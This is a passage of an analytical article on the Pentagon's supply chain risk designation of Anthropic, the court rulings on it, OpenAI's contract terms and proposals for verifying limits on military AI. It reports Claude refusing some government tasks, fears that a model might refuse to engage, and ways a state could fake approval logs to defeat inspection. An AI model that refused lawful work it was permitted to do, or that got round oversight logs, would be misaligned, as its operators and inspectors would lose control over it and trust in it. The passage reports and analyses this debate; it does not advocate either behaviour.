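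In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. They read "manipulate" to mean roughly arrange, operate or control, so training a model to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority noted that Claude had already refused some tasks from government users, and that Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. On free speech, the judges concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

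Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress wrote the law to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

The two main rulings conflict only in part. One applies a statute that uses the term "any person" and the other a statute that uses "an adversary", and a company can be the first without being the second. But the courts reached opposite conclusions about whether the government's motive in the same dispute was retaliation.

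The majority's practical worry is reasonable. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes its fear of models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. If a missile-defence system relied on a model that declined to act, people could die. Applying the exclusion to contractors also makes some sense, because a contractor's system built on Claude would have the same weakness.

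The evidence for that worry was weaker than the language implies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after deployment, and that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

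The majority's reading of "manipulate" is also too broad. Every developer trains its models to do some things and refuse others, so every frontier model has been manipulated in this sense, including those of companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic differs in that the secretary objected. Anthropic similarly argues in its petition that the ruling turns a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The majority could answer that the law still requires a significant risk to national security, and that judging such risks is the secretary's job.

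Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, sides with the government against Lin's decision, which he thinks gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical software reserves control over lawful military uses. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Katsas and Rao had also suggested at a May hearing that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's lack of trust in the company might justify the designation.

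Both sides in effect argued from the same fact, that nobody can fully predict what a frontier model will do. The Pentagon feared that a model would refuse an order to fire, while Anthropic feared that it would fire when it shouldn't. If the Pentagon is right that refusals are too hard to predict for a critical defence system, that is also a reason not to let such a model select targets on its own. Removing a company's restrictions makes refusals rarer but doesn't make the model's other mistakes easier to predict.

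The case continues. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He said its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which are far broader limits than the two Anthropic describes. He may have meant older terms or been reading the remaining two very broadly. A ban on battlefield management would exclude much of what Maven does, but almost none of that work would fall under a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

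### What the refusal achieved

American forces used Claude in the Iran war despite Anthropic's stand, after the talks had collapsed. Even the company's two exclusions would have allowed a person to approve targets that Claude had helped to find. Michael now says the Pentagon doesn't use Claude for "war activities". If that is right, the government's ban removed the model from many more military uses than Anthropic had asked to exclude.

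The dispute also shows that refusal can be expensive. Reuters reports that Anthropic puts its lost business in the billions of dollars. Anthropic, which went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion according to CNBC, could survive this, but a smaller supplier that depended on military contracts probably couldn't. Other companies have seen what happened, so the designation weakens supplier refusal as a general safeguard even if Anthropic eventually wins.

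The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former service secretaries and retired officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Staff at rival companies have some power because few people can build these models. But a restriction that depends on employees objecting in time is fragile, and it does not protect anyone from a government that trains its own models.

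### OpenAI's agreement

Axios reports that other developers accepted the standard of "all lawful use". OpenAI's agreement is the most useful comparison because the company published part of it. OpenAI announced the deal within a day of the government's break with Anthropic and said it kept similar limits. It lists three uses it will not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a social credit system.

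The contract language is weaker than this list. It allows the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes, and bars it from using them to direct autonomous weapons independently only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The 2023 directive doesn't require approval of each attack, so the Pentagon could argue that an autonomous weapon that had passed its reviews would not breach the clause. OpenAI says the agreement refers to the rules as they stood when it signed. If so, later changes to the directive would not loosen the contract, but it would still be no stricter than the 2023 version.

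OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the models. It agreed to provide them only through the cloud, with its own safety systems running and cleared employees involved. Cloud-only delivery constrains some weapons, such as drones that need onboard software because they operate where communications are jammed. But it does little to restrict an agent that runs on a server and commands other weapons, and nothing to restrict a model that ranks targets for an officer.

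| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General rule | Lawful uses, with two exclusions | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | Excluded until the technology is reliable | Excluded where existing rules require human control |
| Recommending targets for a person to approve | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| Main means of enforcement | Contract and the model's training | Contract, cloud-only delivery and OpenAI's own safeguards |
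| Result | Designation as a supply chain risk | Agreement with the Pentagon |

Anthropic's stated limit was firmer, but OpenAI may have more influence over how the military uses its models because it still has a contract, though that influence is untested. OpenAI's safeguards can block a request, which looks much like the behaviour that the appeals court treated as manipulation. A future secretary who disliked a blocked request could make the same case against OpenAI.

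A person approved the target at Minab, so neither company's terms would have changed what happened there. Both companies negotiated over fully autonomous weapons, which hardly anyone has fielded, while software that recommends targets was already in daily use.

### Why limits on software are hard to check

A rule that drones must wait for human approval before attacking is harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which inspectors can count. Drones that look identical may run different programs. Examining the code would confirm only what it did that day, because the owner can install a new program in minutes. No army would willingly show its code to a rival either, since the rival could use it to learn how to deceive the weapon. Compliance is even harder to verify for decision-support software, because the violation may be an officer's rushed decision rather than anything in the program.

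Companies face the same difficulty with their customers, because a developer whose model runs on a classified network may have little idea what users ask it to do. The developer can write a limit into the contract and trust the customer to follow it, or train the limit into the model. Trained refusals work without anyone monitoring use, but they may also block legitimate tasks, and the Washington court has now made them a legal risk.

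Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who work on arms control, proposed in 2013 to check the records of attacks instead of the weapons. Their idea works roughly like this:

1. During each attack, the control station stores what the operator saw, what the operator ordered and when.
2. A program computes a *hash* of the record, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the record later.
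3. The state gives the hash to an international inspectorate but keeps the record secret.
4. If an attack looks suspicious, the inspectorate asks for that one record and checks that its hash still matches.

The state reveals almost nothing in advance, but it can't rewrite the record after an embarrassing attack. Such records would have settled several disputes from recent wars. A log of when officers opened and approved each file would show whether people reviewing Lavender's output took 20 seconds or 20 minutes, and who had looked at the file on the school in Minab.

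A state could cheat by faking the record as the attack happened, for example by having software generate the operator's approval, or by leaving some attacks out. Inspectors could catch omissions by comparing the list of hashes with strikes they knew about from satellites or witnesses. Faked approvals are harder to detect. Even an honest log proves only that somebody pressed a button after a certain time, not that they thought about the decision. But a hundred approvals at ten-second intervals would be fairly convincing evidence that the operator wasn't thinking about each one.

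Inspectors could also check a random sample of attack records. If 1% of a state's attacks broke the rules, inspectors who examined 100 records would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If 0.1% broke the rules, the chance would fall to about 10%. Sampling would therefore often catch routine abuse but would probably miss a rare, disastrous violation. That makes it suitable for target recommenders, where the worry is habitual careless approval, but not for nuclear launch, where even one violation would be unacceptable.

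Another approach for frontier models is to monitor the chips that train them. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that AI chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later check whether a training run matched its owner's declaration. This could work because the largest models need thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. Inspectors could learn that a state had trained a powerful model, but not whether officers used it to plan fuel deliveries or to choose targets. They would miss small recognition models, since a modest number of ordinary chips can train them.

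Physical restrictions are the easiest to check. Inspectors could confirm that a launch control needs two people to turn keys and that no cable connects it to the warning computers, although they would have to trust that nobody added a cable after they left. They could also check a limit on producing anti-personnel drones, because production would leave evidence in factories, purchases and exports. Negotiators may do better to look for physical limits than to try to define acceptable software.

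Some checks don't require trust between rivals. A parliament, court or inspector general with the right clearances could examine its own country's logs without showing them to an enemy. The United States has the institutions for this, and the Senate has a bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, according to The Vanguard USA. Domestic inspection can't reassure another government, but the most common harm so far has come from armed forces approving bad targets under their own rules. Governments could start checking their own forces for this without waiting for the CCW.
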